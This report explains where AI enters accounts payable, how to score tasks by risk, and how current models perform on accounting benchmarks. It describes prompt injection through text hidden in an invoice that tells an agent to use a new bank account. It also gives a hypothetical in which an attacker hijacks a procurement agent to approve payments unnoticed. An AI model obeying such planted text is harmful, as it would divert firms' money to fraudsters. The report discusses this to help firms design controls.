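# AI in accounts payable and the finance back office: which tasks are safe to automate first, and which are not

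## How an invoice becomes a payment, and where AI enters

Accounts payable (AP) is the work of receiving, checking, recording and paying suppliers' bills. AP staff work alongside the people who keep the general ledger, the central record of the organisation's accounts, from which accountants prepare its financial statements. Invoices arrive in large numbers and look much alike, so AP was an early target for automation. Vendors have for years sold software that scans an invoice and routes it to a manager. More recently they have added language models, which can read and write ordinary text, and AI agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out several steps, such as looking up an order, comparing it with a bill and filling in a form.

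The harm a mistake does depends a good deal on where it falls in the sequence. A clerk can fix a misread total on a draft in a minute, but if the payment has already left the bank, someone has to ask the supplier for the money back. The step between the two is a commit step, the action that makes an outcome take effect: sending a message, posting an entry, changing a record or releasing money. A proposal is an AI output that has no effect until a person commits it.

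### One invoice, step by step

Take an invoice for $3,500 of equipment, and suppose that the buyer is large enough to have a full AP department.

The process starts with supplier set-up, before any invoice exists. Traditionally, someone outside AP, often in purchasing, checks that the seller is a real company, for instance by comparing its tax number with the tax authority's records. They then enter it in the supplier master file, which holds the details of each approved supplier, including its bank account. The Washington State Auditor's Office's *Accounts Payable Guide* (2021), a handbook for local governments, lists adding or editing suppliers among the tasks an AP clerk should not do. Supplier set-up doesn't change the ledger, but every later payment to the supplier goes to the bank account in this file.

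A buyer then issues a purchase order, which has no effect on the ledger. When the equipment arrives, a receiving clerk records what came. According to *Purchase cycle ledger impact*, documentation from the business-software maker Frappe, goods bought for stock change the accounts on receipt, while services usually do not until the bill comes.

The invoice then arrives by post, email or a supplier website. A clerk logs it, which adds it to a queue of work but changes no other record. The Washington State Auditor's Office advises accepting invoices through only one channel, to guard against paying the same bill twice.

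In data capture, the clerk copies the supplier's name, the invoice number, the date and the amounts into a draft record. Most AP software warns of a duplicate when the same number and date recur for the same supplier, so if a clerk enters the same invoice as "INV-104" one week and "INV104" the next, the software may not give a warning.

Coding means assigning the bill to an account, a cost centre (the department that bears the cost) and a tax code. The clerk enters the code on the draft, and the manager who approves the invoice usually accepts the code too. Coding needs judgement because a $3,500 bill for a machine part, for example, could be recorded as a new asset or a repair, and the choice changes the firm's reported profit for the month.

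The three-way match compares the invoice with the purchase order and the record of goods received. If quantities and prices agree, perhaps within a small tolerance, the invoice is marked "matched" and moves on. If they disagree, it becomes an exception, an item that goes to a person because it fails a rule or threshold. Here that person is an AP clerk or the buyer. Software has long done this comparison. Microsoft's *Three-way matching policies* describes how an administrator can require approval before anyone posts an invoice with discrepancies. The Washington guide tells managers not to drop the match to save time.

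The budget holder can approve invoices up to a set amount. Approval changes only the invoice's status. AP staff check the approver's name against a list of approval limits. The Washington guide recommends against circulating this list widely because it would help a forger.

Only now, for this purchase, does the ledger change. A journal entry is a record of equal debits and credits, and posting is the act that makes it part of the ledger. Debits stand on the left and credits on the right, as OpenStax's *Use Journal Entries to Record Transactions and Post to T-Accounts* explains; a debit increases an asset and a credit increases a debt. In the textbook's own example, OpenStax records the $3,500 purchase like this:

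| 5 January | Debit | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | $3,500 | |
| Accounts Payable | | $3,500 |

An AP clerk or an accountant traditionally commits the entry, and some systems show this step on screen. Microsoft's *Vendor invoices overview* describes an invoice form where a "Submit" button replaces the "Post" button once the firm requires review, so clicking it proposes the entry instead of committing it.

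The firm owes the money but has not paid it. A clerk groups the invoices that are due into a payment batch, which changes the list of scheduled payments, and a supervisor reviews that list. Payment release is the authorisation that sends a prepared payment to the bank. Someone with signing authority who did not prepare the batch gives this authorisation. A second entry of $3,500 then debits Accounts Payable and credits Bank, which clears the debt. The supervisor checks the payments made against the scheduled payments for any changes.

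Two checks follow payment. In bank reconciliation, an employee who had no part in preparing or approving the payment compares the bank's statement with the ledger, marks the items that agree and investigates the rest. At the month-end close, accountants post adjusting entries for whatever the daily records missed, a senior accountant reviews them, and the firm closes the period to further posting. Equal debit and credit totals don't show that the accounts are correct. The sample company in the OpenStax textbook ends January with $34,000 of each, but some of its balances are still wrong. The totals would also have agreed if the clerk had coded the equipment as a repair.

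Auditors call these later checks detective controls because they find errors after they happen. They call the match and the approvals preventive controls. US federal agencies follow *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), issued by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress. The standards tell managers to consider preventive controls first and warn that a detective control's effectiveness depends on how promptly errors are corrected. If a reconciliation finds a payment to a fraudster three weeks later, it may be too late to recover any of the money.

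### Why the steps have different owners

Segregation of duties is the rule that no one person or system may set up, approve, record and pay the same transaction. The Arizona General Accounting Office's *State of Arizona Accounting Manual* (2015) sorts the work into four kinds: authorising transactions, recording them, holding the assets, and reconciling the records with the assets. Under its rules, for example, people who enter payment requests should not approve them, and people who prepare or approve them should not reconcile the bank statements. A clerk who could both add suppliers and prepare payments could invent a supplier and pay it, and one who also reconciled the bank account could hide the fraud.

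Some organisations divide the work even further. The University of Toledo's internal audit checklist, *Finance and Accounting*, lists fourteen functions to keep separate. The Research Foundation for SUNY, which administers research funds for New York's state university, does not let staff who can import journal entries also post them. Small firms do not have enough staff to divide the work this way. GAO accepts this and asks for alternative controls where there are too few people. It also concedes that separating duties fails when two employees collude.

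These texts are mostly about people, but their logic also applies to software. According to the Washington guide, no user, not even the manager, should be able to create, approve and process a transaction from start to finish. An AI agent works through a user account too. It has no motive to steal, but it can carry one misreading from the draft to the bank without an independent check, and outsiders can try to steer it. Prompt injection is text in a document or message that an AI system wrongly treats as an instruction, such as a line in tiny type on an invoice with an instruction to use a new bank account. If the agent that reads the invoice can also edit the master file and release payments, one successful injection can affect all three steps. Splitting the work between two agents helps less than splitting it between two people if both agents run on the same model, because text that misleads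 one may well mislead the other.

### Fixed rules and language models

Vendors use "AI" for quite different technologies. Microsoft's *Automate your Accounts Payable process with invoice capture* applies the term to optical character recognition (OCR), which turns the image of a document into text, and to robotic process automation (RPA), in which a scripted bot repeats the clicks a clerk would make. Both can be called fixed-rule automation, because the system does the same thing each time it is given the same document and settings. Its errors are therefore consistent, and whoever finds one can usually write a rule to prevent it.

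A language model builds its answer piece by piece, choosing each piece according to probabilities, so its output can vary on the same input. It might code an invoice to Equipment on Monday and the same invoice to Repairs on Tuesday. Operators can reduce the randomness, but the result may still change if the invoice's layout, the wording of the instructions or the vendor's version of the model changes. One correct answer on a test invoice is therefore weaker evidence of reliability for a model than for a script. But a model can handle material that no one wrote a rule for, such as a supplier's rambling email about three part-deliveries and a credit note.

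GAO says that automated controls tend to be more reliable than manual ones because they are less prone to human error. That argument is sound for a rule that blocks any invoice above the ordered price, but weaker for a model that judges whether a price looks reasonable. Many products use a model to read the invoice and fixed rules to check what it read. They usually connect the two with a confidence threshold, the score above which a system's output goes through without review. The threshold is a fixed rule, but the score may come from the model, which can give a wrong answer a high score.

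### Four levels of authority

The next step is to establish who commits a system's output, whether the system runs on rules or on a model. There are four possible levels, and they describe a task rather than a product.

| Level | What the AI system does | What a person does | The $3,500 invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Drafts | Produces text or a suggestion | Does the task, using or ignoring the draft | Draft email asking the supplier for a missing order number |
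| 2. Proposes | Prepares the complete action | Commits or refuses each one | Coded entry waits for the clerk to press "Post" |
| 3. Commits within limits | Completes whatever passes the limits | Sees the exceptions | Matched invoices under $5,000 post themselves; the rest wait |
| 4. Commits alone | Completes every action | Sees nothing beforehand | Every invoice posts, whatever its size |

In Sage Intacct's *Accounts Payable*, the software fills in draft bills and a person reviews them, which puts the task at level 2. A payment-batch agent from the software company Coupa is also at level 2, because it leaves release to a person or a separate system, according to PYMNTS's *One AI Agent, 2,395 Payments. Still No Final Say*. Protection at this level depends on the reviewer's catch rate, the share of errors found before they take effect. If a clerk approves everything unread, the catch rate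 is zero and the task is effectively at level 4.

Level 3 is the widest of the four levels, since it includes both a $50 limit and a $50,000 limit. It also predates language models. Microsoft's *Use workflow and product match receipts* describes a fixed-rule workflow with an automated posting task, which lets imported invoices continue through the process without a clerk.

A single product can span several levels. AppZen (2026), which sells agents for the AP inbox, says that its software answers questions about payment status, places holds on suspected duplicates and automatically rejects invoices that lack a purchase order. But it says the software sends every request to change a bank account to the staff who manage suppliers, with a risk rating attached. A rejection takes effect just as a payment does, though a supplier whose invoice is wrongly rejected will probably complain within days.

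### The all-in-one agents of late 2026

By October 2026, vendors were selling agents that cover most of the sequence, with a setting for how much the agents may do alone. The descriptions below are the vendors' own claims and are not backed by independent tests.

Tipalti (2026), a payments-software company, announced an "AP Agent" that connects invoice capture, coding, approvals, payments and reconciliation in one workflow. Tipalti says that, unlike automation based on predefined rules, the agent draws on a supplier's history, ledger data and company policies, and applies users' corrections to later invoices. Customers choose which tasks the agent handles alone and which need a person's approval, and can let it handle more alone as their confidence grows. In this report's terms, they can move each task from level 2 to level 3 or beyond. Tipalti also promises a complete audit trail and reasons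 for each value the agent fills in. The announcement gives no error rate, so buyers cannot use it to judge when more confidence would be justified.

The same month, BILL, whose platform serves smaller businesses, announced a central hub where customers can see what its AI has done, switch tools on or off and control how much the AI does for them. A companion feature compares each invoice with the supplier's billing history before anyone schedules the payment. BILL says this check detected an average of $138,000 in "mistakes or unusual payments" per customer across August and September. Unusual payments may be correct, however, and the total doesn't measure how many errors the check caught or missed. A year earlier, BILL had been promoting "touchless" receipts, with 92% accuracy on transactions that AI processed entirely. If that figure counts whole transactions, eight in every hundred were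 processed incorrectly. The newer emphasis on control fits BILL's finding that only 19% of small-business leaders trust AI "completely".

Other vendors describe the boundary differently or don't specify it. The Paypers' *Basware launches AI agents for autonomous invoice processing* reported that Basware, a Finnish invoicing company, passes every agent action through "autonomy gates" that apply the customer's rules and risk limits. SAP's *Accounts Payable Assistant* includes an agent that handles payment requests from documents and emails, "triggering payments", but the product page does not specify who approves those payments, which is the first thing for a buyer to ask.

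An adjustable setting also creates a new commit step. Whoever moves a task from level 2 to level 3 in effect approves in advance every transaction that then passes without review. Tipalti and BILL say "users" and "finance teams" can change the setting, but they don't name a role. Under segregation of duties, the clerk whose queue the change would shorten should not be able to make it. Under GAO's standard, agencies should already divide responsibility for their information technology so that no individual can override an automated process.

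## How to score a finance task before automating it

A finance manager who can move a task from level 2 to level 3 with one setting first needs to know how accurate the tool is, what a wrong output would cost, and how often someone would catch it in time. The vendor's accuracy figure isn't enough on its own, because a 1% error rate matters far less for draft emails than for payments.

Much of the accounting profession's guidance on this comes from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a joint body of five accounting and auditing associations. Firms use its 2013 framework more than any other to evaluate their controls over financial reporting, according to Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI*. In February 2026 COSO published guidance on applying that framework to generative AI, which produces new text, images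 or code.

Emett, Eulerich and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)*, tell managers to decide first whether generative AI is the right tool, because fixed-rule automation is sometimes more reliable and less risky. OpenAI, which sells language models, gives similar advice in *A practical guide to building agents*. It reserves agents for work with complex decisions, unwieldy rules or a lot of free text, and says that a rule-based solution may otherwise be enough. For example, rules may be enough for the three-way match when all three records arrive as structured data.

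The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which five other national cyber agencies co-wrote, suggests cutting low-value processes altogether. For instance, a firm that persuades its largest suppliers to send electronic invoices no longer needs software to read their PDFs.

### Splitting a product into tasks

One product may read invoices, match them and chase suppliers for missing details, but these tasks carry different risks. Emett and colleagues sort uses of generative AI into eight capability types by what the system does. The finance examples in the table are illustrations, some adapted from the guidance.

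| Capability type | What the system does | Finance example |
|---|---|---|
| Data extraction and ingestion | Captures raw data | Reads the total on an invoice |
| Data transformation and integration | Cleans and combines data | Converts suppliers' product names into the firm's own categories |
| Automated transaction processing and reconciliation | Completes high-volume tasks | Matches invoices to purchase orders |
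| Workflow orchestration and autonomous task execution | Coordinates and carries out several steps | Gathers month-end records and assigns follow-up work |
| Judgment, forecasting and insight generation | Produces forecasts and draft analyses | Predicts next month's cash needs |
| AI-powered monitoring and continuous review | Scans for anomalies | Flags duplicate supplier records |
| Knowledge retrieval and summarization | Condenses large amounts of information | Summarises a change in tax rules |
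| Human–AI collaboration | Helps a person through a chat interface | Answers a clerk's question about a bill |

Other accounts of the guidance use slightly different names. For example, Journal of Accountancy's *COSO creates audit-ready guidance for governing generative AI* lists "regulatory intelligence" instead of knowledge retrieval.

The types are useful for making an inventory, but a task's type alone doesn't determine its risk. Transaction processing, for example, covers both a system that suggests a match and one that posts the invoice. KPMG's *COSO releases GenAI roadmap* (2026) warns that a firm that assesses each capability separately can miss problems at the hand-offs between them, and recommends then reviewing the process as a whole. For instance, the extraction step might read a blurred "8" as a "3" and pass on the number without its low confidence score, so the coding step would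 receive nothing to indicate that the number is doubtful.

Whatever the type, Emett and colleagues want firms to treat a model's output as a claim that needs validation, because a model can be wrong and still sound confident. They ask for human checks in proportion to the risk. They say a firm choosing its controls should consider the effect of an error, how fast the harm can spread and how hard the error is to detect. The guidance is not binding. KPMG notes that it neither updates the 2013 framework nor lists every risk, and Deloitte advises against reading it as a rulebook.

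The Australian Signals Directorate and its fellow cyber agencies are stricter, saying that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. On a plain reading, this rules out an agent that releases payments, however good its controls, but not a model that only suggests an account code, because the advice is about systems that take actions. A finance team that accepts the rule still has to work out which of its tasks are low-risk.

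### Seven questions to ask of a task

The questions below draw on COSO's criteria and on similar lists from OpenAI and from IMDA, Singapore's technology regulator.

| Question | Answer that lowers the risk | Answer that raises it |
|---|---|---|
| What does the output change? | A draft or a work queue | The supplier master file, the ledger or the bank balance |
| Can someone undo it, and at what cost? | A clerk corrects a field | The firm has to ask for its money back |
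| How soon does an error show? | The same day | At the year-end audit, or never |
| How large can one error be? | A fixed limit keeps it small | Only the bank balance limits it |
| Can one fault repeat across many items? | Each item stands alone | One wrong setting miscodes every bill from a supplier |
| Do outsiders write what the system reads? | It reads only the firm's own records | It reads invoices and emails |
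| How much judgement does the task need? | A clerk could look up the answer | Two good accountants could disagree |

To judge what a system's output can change, a firm should look at the system's permissions rather than its purpose. If an agent exists only to answer suppliers' queries but its login can edit bank details, the firm should score it as a system that edits bank details. The Australian Signals Directorate illustrates the danger with a hypothetical procurement agent that has broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool connected to the agent, inherits that access, and uses it to change contracts and approve payments without triggering an alert. The logs look normal because every action came from the agent's own account. OpenAI suggests rating each tool separately as low, medium or high risk, based on factors such as whether it can write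 data and how much money is at stake. A firm can then let an agent look up invoices freely but make it pause before it changes one.

Undoing a change made in the software may not undo its consequences. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a change is harder to reverse once it creates obligations, such as a contract or a sale. An accountant can cancel a wrong posting with a second entry, but if the firm has already sent that month's accounts to its lender, it also has to explain why the figures were wrong.

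Naming the event that would reveal an error helps in judging how soon it would show. An underpaid supplier will usually complain, while an overpaid one may not. In a case example from Emett and colleagues, an accounting team used AI to record expected expenses before the bills arrived, based on past invoices. When one supplier switched from monthly to quarterly billing, the system stopped recording the monthly expense. Nobody complained, because no bill or payment was wrong. The accountants found the gap in their month-end analysis, which delayed the close and contributed to an adjustment the following month.

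IMDA lists exposure to untrusted outside data as a factor that makes harm more likely. In AP this applies to almost every task, since suppliers write the invoices and most of the emails, so a more useful question is whether an outsider's text can reach a step that commits something. If a model can only read a supplier's email and draft a reply, and a clerk reads the draft before sending it, a prompt injection can at worst produce a bad draft.

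A task that requires judgement is harder to score because its errors are harder to count. If two accountants disagree about whether a $3,500 part is an asset or a repair, there is no agreed answer against which to check the model's account code. A reviewer may then accept a poor choice because it looks defensible.

IMDA describes how Dayos, a Singapore company that sells automation software, used a shorter version of this exercise on its own IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could reverse it and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of requests, such as password resets, went into a tier where an AI agent acts without an engineer's approval, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. Another 30% need an engineer's approval before anything happens. The agent doesn't handle the last 10%, which includes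 changes to permissions. Updates to the chart of accounts, the list of accounts that staff can code bills to, fall in the middle tier. The engineer who approves them can tell whether an update will work technically, but an accountant is better placed to tell whether the new account makes sense. The case study is the company's own description and gives no error rates.

The seven answers should set a ceiling on how far a task is automated, rather than be added into one score. If an error would be large and hard to undo, the task stays at level 2 even if everything else about it looks safe. In a combined score, a good answer to one question can hide a bad answer to another. For example, releasing a payment takes little judgement once the approvals are in place, but the money is hard to recover if the payment is wrong.

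### Estimating the monthly loss

The questions show where the danger lies but don't show whether a check is worth its cost. For that, a rough estimate is enough:

monthly loss = N × p × (1 − c) × L

N is the number of items a month, and p is the error rate, the share of items the system gets wrong. c is the catch rate, the share of errors that are caught, so 1 − c is the share that gets through. L is the average loss from an error that gets through, which is usually not the amount on the invoice. If the system miscodes a $3,500 bill, the firm loses some time and gets a less accurate report, but a $3,500 payment to the wrong account could cost the full sum, less whatever the firm recovers.

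All the inputs in this example are invented. A firm codes 5,000 invoices and makes 3,000 payments a month, and it is considering reducing its review of both.

| Task | N | p | Errors | c | Errors that get through | L | Monthly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, current review | 5,000 | 4% | 200 | 80% | 40 | $20 | $800 |
| Coding, less review | 5,000 | 4% | 200 | 40% | 120 | $20 | $2,400 |
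| Payments, current review | 3,000 | 0.1% | 3 | 90% | 0.3 | $8,000 | $2,400 |
| Payments, less review | 3,000 | 0.1% | 3 | 30% | 2.1 | $8,000 | $16,800 |

Cutting review costs $14,400 a month for payments and $1,600 a month for coding, even though the system is forty times more accurate on payments.

Either cut saves money only if the staff time saved is worth more than the extra losses. Suppose the firm stops reviewing a random half of its invoices for coding, which lowers the catch rate from 80% to 40%. It skips 2,500 reviews and loses an extra $1,600, or 64 cents per skipped review. If a clerk's time costs $30 an hour, the cut saves money as long as a review takes more than about 77 seconds. For payments, the firm would skip two-thirds of its reviews, or 2,000 a month, and lose an extra $7.20 for each, so the cut would save money only if a review took more than about 14 minutes. Using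 a confidence threshold to choose which reviews to skip could work better than choosing at random, if the scores are reliable.

Running the estimate with c at zero shows how much depends on the check. The coding loss would then be $4,000 a month and the payment loss $24,000. Singapore's central bank has proposed a similar comparison for financial institutions. The law firm Baker McKenzie's summary of the proposal, *Singapore*, describes rating each AI use before controls and again after them.

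The estimate is only as accurate as its inputs, and p and c are the hardest to obtain. Measured error rates vary widely between models and tasks, and reviewers often catch fewer errors than their managers assume. A firm that doesn't know its catch rate can try a low and a high value. If the two values lead to different decisions, the firm needs to measure the rate before it removes the review.

### What the average hides

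In the table, coding with less review and payments with current review both cost $2,400 a month on average, but payment losses vary much more from month to month. The coding loss comes from about 120 small errors a month, so most months look alike. The payment loss comes from an average of 0.3 errors a month. If those errors occur independently, about three months in four pass without any loss, and each of the others costs $8,000 or more. A manager who looks at a single quarter without losses could therefore conclude that the payment task is safe.

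The $8,000 is an average, and some errors may cost far more. The average would be the same if 99 in every 100 uncaught errors cost about $3,030 each and the last one cost $500,000. The firm could then expect a $500,000 loss about once in 28 years with current review, or about once every four years with less review. A large company might accept that risk, but a firm with $300,000 in the bank could not survive the loss. The score should therefore list the largest possible loss on its own line beside the average. The firm can limit that loss with a fixed rule that sends every payment above a certain amount to a person.

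Errors that share one cause are harder to foresee. Emett and colleagues warn that a small mistake in how a system maps data from one format to another can silently corrupt large datasets. In one of their examples, a tool that read discount terms in supplier contracts recorded "no discount" when a new template used unfamiliar wording. In another, a delivery company changed its data format, and its fuel surcharges disappeared from the cost reports.

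Faults of this kind can make the estimate badly wrong, because the catch rate may collapse just as the error rate rises. The example of 5,000 invoices shows how, with new invented figures. In nine months out of ten, the system miscodes 1% of the invoices and reviewers catch 90% of the errors, so the loss is $100. In the tenth month, the vendor updates its model, 31% of the codes are wrong, and reviewers catch none of them because every wrong code looks plausible. That month costs $31,000. The average error rate is still 4%, and a firm that combined it with the 90% catch rate from its ordinary months would expect to lose $400 a month, when the true average is $3,190.

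It is better to estimate the ordinary month and the bad month separately, and to ask how long the bad one could last. If the firm noticed the faulty update after one working day out of twenty, the loss would be about $1,550. Emett and colleagues describe a legal team that reversed a harmful software update within 24 hours, but a quarterly check had flagged the problem, and a fault can do a lot of damage in a quarter. One advantage of a shared cause is that once someone finds the first error, they know where to look for the rest, provided the firm has recorded which version of the system processed each item.

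The estimate fits fraud badly because a firm measures p on ordinary invoices, most of them honest, whereas a fraudster writes invoices to make the system fail and can reuse any wording that works. For fraud, the firm should instead work out how much someone could take if they controlled everything the system reads. It needs a limit on the total the system can commit in a day as well as on each payment, because a fraudster can send many small invoices.

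## How reliable current models are at accounting work

The loss estimate needs an error rate, which few buyers have measured. The best public evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with known answers. Models have long done well on professional exams. GPT-4, released in 2023, averaged 85.1% across four exams for accountants, auditors and tax advisers. But exam questions supply facts that an accountant usually has to find in invoices, contracts and ledgers. Three benchmarks from 2026 come closer to that work.

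### The APEX-Accounting test

The most demanding of these benchmarks is *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, July 2026). Mercor, which sells expert-written data for training AI models, built it with Ramp, which sells finance software. It has 160 tasks set in ten invented companies, each frozen at a month-end close. Forty-two accounting experts, with a median of 11 years' experience, created the benchmark and planted contradictions in the companies' files.

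Each task starts with a short request like one a manager might send, such as to reconcile one account for December. The request doesn't include the method and rarely includes the names of the files. An AI agent has to find the evidence itself, in 7.5 files on average, using tools that read documents, run code and operate accounting software. A second language model marks the agent's answer against a list of yes-or-no criteria, 13.7 per task on average. Its marks matched the majority of three human experts on 97.1% of a sample of 1,687 criteria.

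Each of nine models attempted every task eight times. The main score, which gives partial credit, is the average share of criteria met over three of those runs. The other columns in the table count only answers that met every criterion.

| Model (developer) | Criteria met | Solved in a single run | Solved at least once in eight runs | Solved in all eight runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 56.4% | 9.5% | 20.1% | 1.9% |
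| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | 52.6% | 7.7% | 21.5% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 51.5% | 8.4% | 17.9% | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 48.0% | 4.1% | 13.7% | 0.7% |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | 42.7% | 4.0% | 14.5% | 0% |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 40.8% | 4.1% | 13.8% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code (Moonshot AI) | 37.0% | 2.9% | 11.2% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 32.4% | 2.6% | 9.4% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B (Alibaba) | 24.4% | 0.2% | 1.9% | 0% |

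The most consistent model solved 2.6% of the 160 tasks, or about four, in every run. On 93 tasks, no model produced a fully correct answer in any run.

Full marks are a strict standard, since a model that met each criterion 95% of the time, independently of the others, would meet all 14 on a typical task in about half its runs. Some criteria are also minor. In a sample task from Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting*, three separate criteria require the balance in one record, the balance in a second, and the difference between them. All three figures are zero. An answer that gave both balances but left out the difference could fail the task, though an accountant might find it usable.

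People can do these tasks, however. Benchek and colleagues gave 20 of them to independent experts who had not seen them before, and the experts' answers differed from the reference answers on only 3 of 276 criteria. This shows that the files contained what an accountant needed, though it was a quality check and did not compare people with models.

Results varied less between types of task than between models.

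| Type of task | What the agent does | Tasks | Best model, criteria met | Weakest model, criteria met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconciliation | Compares two sources and explains or corrects the differences | 61 | 59.4% | 28.5% |
| Data entry | Posts or updates journal entries, supplier bills and invoices | 26 | 58.6% | 20.9% |
| Variance analysis | Explains why results differ from the budget or an earlier period | 28 | 57.2% | 24.9% |
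| Schedules and accruals | Calculates costs that belong to the month and carries balances into the close | 45 | 51.0% | 20.6% |

Data entry is the work closest to accounts payable, and even there the best model missed about two in five criteria. Every model had its lowest score, or tied for its lowest, on schedules and accruals. Benchek and colleagues attribute this to the number of steps and the amount of judgement those tasks require.

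### Why consistency matters for unattended work

Having a model attempt a task eight times is useful if someone can recognise the correct answer. At level 2, where a person commits each action, a reviewer could discard a bad reconciliation and ask for another. At level 4, the first answer takes effect, so a firm can learn very little about unattended work from the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in eight runs.

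Claude Fable 5's performance was uneven. It fully solved a task in 9.5% of single runs. Over eight attempts per task, it solved 20.1% of tasks at least once, compared with about 55% if its successes had been spread randomly across the tasks. Even on the tasks it solved at least once, it succeeded in only about 47% of runs. It solved fewer than one in ten of those tasks every time, so one correct reconciliation is weak evidence that the next will be correct.

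A firm codes each invoice only once, so the error rate in the loss estimate corresponds to the single-run success rate. Success in every run matters more for recurring work, such as a monthly accrual. An agent that gets that accrual right 90% of the time has only about a 28% chance of completing a year without an error.

### How the best models failed

Benchek and colleagues examined 74 low-scoring runs by the three best models. Experts confirmed that the models had made mistakes, and a language model then sorted the failures by cause. Reasoning errors accounted for 53, incomplete or careless information gathering for 10, missed instructions for 8 and poor planning for 3, while none came from using a tool wrongly.

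None of the 74 cases was classified as a wrong calculation either. The two largest groups were faulty logic about non-numerical facts (22 cases) and wrong methods of filtering or combining data (16). Checking that debits equal credits would not catch errors like these.

In one case, an organisation held $15,000 under a donor's restriction. Claude Fable 5 found a report by a programme director, treated it as the donor's written authorisation and released the balance. The equivalent in accounts payable would be accepting a project manager's email saying "the work is finished" as the budget holder's approval to pay.

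In another example, from a public practice set, a law firm had spent $23,500 on contract lawyers for one client's case. The firm should have capitalised these fees, which means recording them as an asset, in an account for costs advanced on clients' behalf. The test's designers had planted an error in the books by recording the fees as an expense, which understated the firm's profit.

Muse Spark 1.1 had to reconcile that account. It compared the ledger of client advances with the general ledger, found a balance of zero in both, and reported that the general ledger needed no adjustment. Both balances were zero because the fees were in the wrong account. The agent had found the lawyers' bills but never opened the addendum that set out how to treat them. It met 11 of the 24 criteria. A busy reviewer could easily have approved the work, because the final message listed several successful checks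 and only one small labelling correction, worth $2,950.

Different models sometimes make the same mistake. In a task about moving goods from production into finished stock, GPT-5.6 Sol and Muse Spark 1.1 both took a figure from the same unsuitable source and posted a wrong cost variance. A firm that uses one model to check another can't assume the two will fail independently, even if they come from different developers.

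Changing the software around the models made little difference on average. Ramp helped to build a version, modelled on its own systems, that blocks repeated tool calls and lets an agent delegate parts of a task. This version raised the share of criteria met by an average of 1.2 percentage points, and only Grok 4.5's gain, 7.5 points, was statistically reliable. It left out Ramp's specialised accounting skills, so the results do not show how well Ramp's product performs.

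Some models performed much better with a higher spending limit. Claude Fable 5 met 11.8% of criteria with a limit of $1 per task and 55.2% with a limit of $50, where the average run cost $32.36. Muse Spark 1.1 met 47.2% with the $1 limit. A vendor can therefore advertise a strong model and still deliver weak results if it limits spending on each document.

### What limits the APEX-Accounting results

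The tasks were selected for difficulty, so they are not a fair sample of accounting work. Benchek and colleagues started with 599 candidate tasks, found that leading models scored consistently high on them, and kept the companies and tasks on which three of those models did worst. The 56.4% is a score on this harder subset, and the same models would have scored higher on the full set. Benchek and colleagues acknowledge that the selection may have lowered the scores of models related to the three they used.

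The agents could not ask anyone a question. The designers removed 24 tasks in which the right response was to refuse or to ask for clarification. A clerk who doubted the donor's authorisation could have phoned the donor, but the test can't show whether an agent would have thought to.

Most of the files are synthetic, and the tasks leave out tax, audit and multi-currency work. AccountingBench has more realistic data because it uses the books of a real software company, but it covers only one business. Both sponsors also have commercial interests, since low scores support demand for Mercor's training data and Ramp sells automation for the same kind of work. Mercor keeps the main test set private so that developers can't train on it, but this also prevents outsiders from checking how those tasks are marked.

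Newer models score higher. In November 2026, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* put Google's Gemini 4 Argon first with 71.5% of criteria met, plus or minus 4.8 points, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon at 70.7% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 70.4%. These figures are not directly comparable with July's because Mercor had since cut the set to 100 tasks, started averaging four runs instead of three, and begun penalising answers that hedge between several possibilities. Mercor still concludes that agents cannot reliably close the books, because the best models fully complete only a small share of tasks on the first try.

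### Shorter tasks with the facts supplied

DualEntry, which sells accounting software with AI built in, runs a test that is closer to routine bookkeeping. It has 101 tasks in eight categories, including transaction classification, accounts payable and month-end close. Each task supplies a list of accounts and only the facts the model needs, and DualEntry uses fixed rules to mark the answer right or wrong. In an example from Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting*, a company pays $450 to Staples, the office-supplies retailer, and the model has to assign the payment to an account such as "Office Supplies".

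Top scores rose quickly during 2026. In March, GPT-5.4 led 19 models with 77.3% (Chun, 2026, *AI Accounting Benchmark*). By August, Grok 4.5 led 42 models with 84.2% (Abaza, 2026, *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting (2026)*). Chun and Abaza both work for DualEntry.

Scores by task type are more useful to a buyer than total scores. DualEntry's *Claude Opus 4.7 Dethrones GPT-5.4 on Accounting AI Benchmark* (2026) reports that in April, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 92% on transaction classification and journal entries but only 50% on month-end close. Other models did much worse on journal entries. Ignacio Brasca, the engineer who built the test, told Accounting Today that a model could score 92% on classification but only 30–40% on journal entries, which require exact debits and credits over several lines. In bank reconciliation, he said, models that are good at arithmetic tend to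 score above 90%, while those that leave out deposits still on their way to the bank "fail hard".

These percentages come from only 12 or 13 questions per category, so 92% is about 12 right out of 13, and one more mistake would lower the score by nearly eight points. Some published figures are also hard to explain. DualEntry scored Claude Opus 4.6 at 38.6% in March and 80.2% in August, without explaining the change. In a guest article for CFO.com, Chun put GPT-4 at 39.8%, while DualEntry's own pages list 19.8%. Chun (2026), in *AI Still Fails One-Third of Real Accounting Tasks*, acknowledges that test design and question wording influence the results.

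DualEntry advises surrounding models with validation rules and human review. The advice is sensible, but it also describes the product DualEntry sells, as Chun openly acknowledges in the CFO.com article.

### From source documents to accounts

*FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), an academic benchmark, tests the work between coding a single payment and closing the books. Six models received bundles of invoices, bank statements, contracts and irrelevant documents from invented businesses. The models had to write the journal entries, cite the documents behind each one and produce a balance sheet. In 230 of the 710 bundles, the documents contradicted each other, and the correct response was to report the contradiction and produce no accounts.

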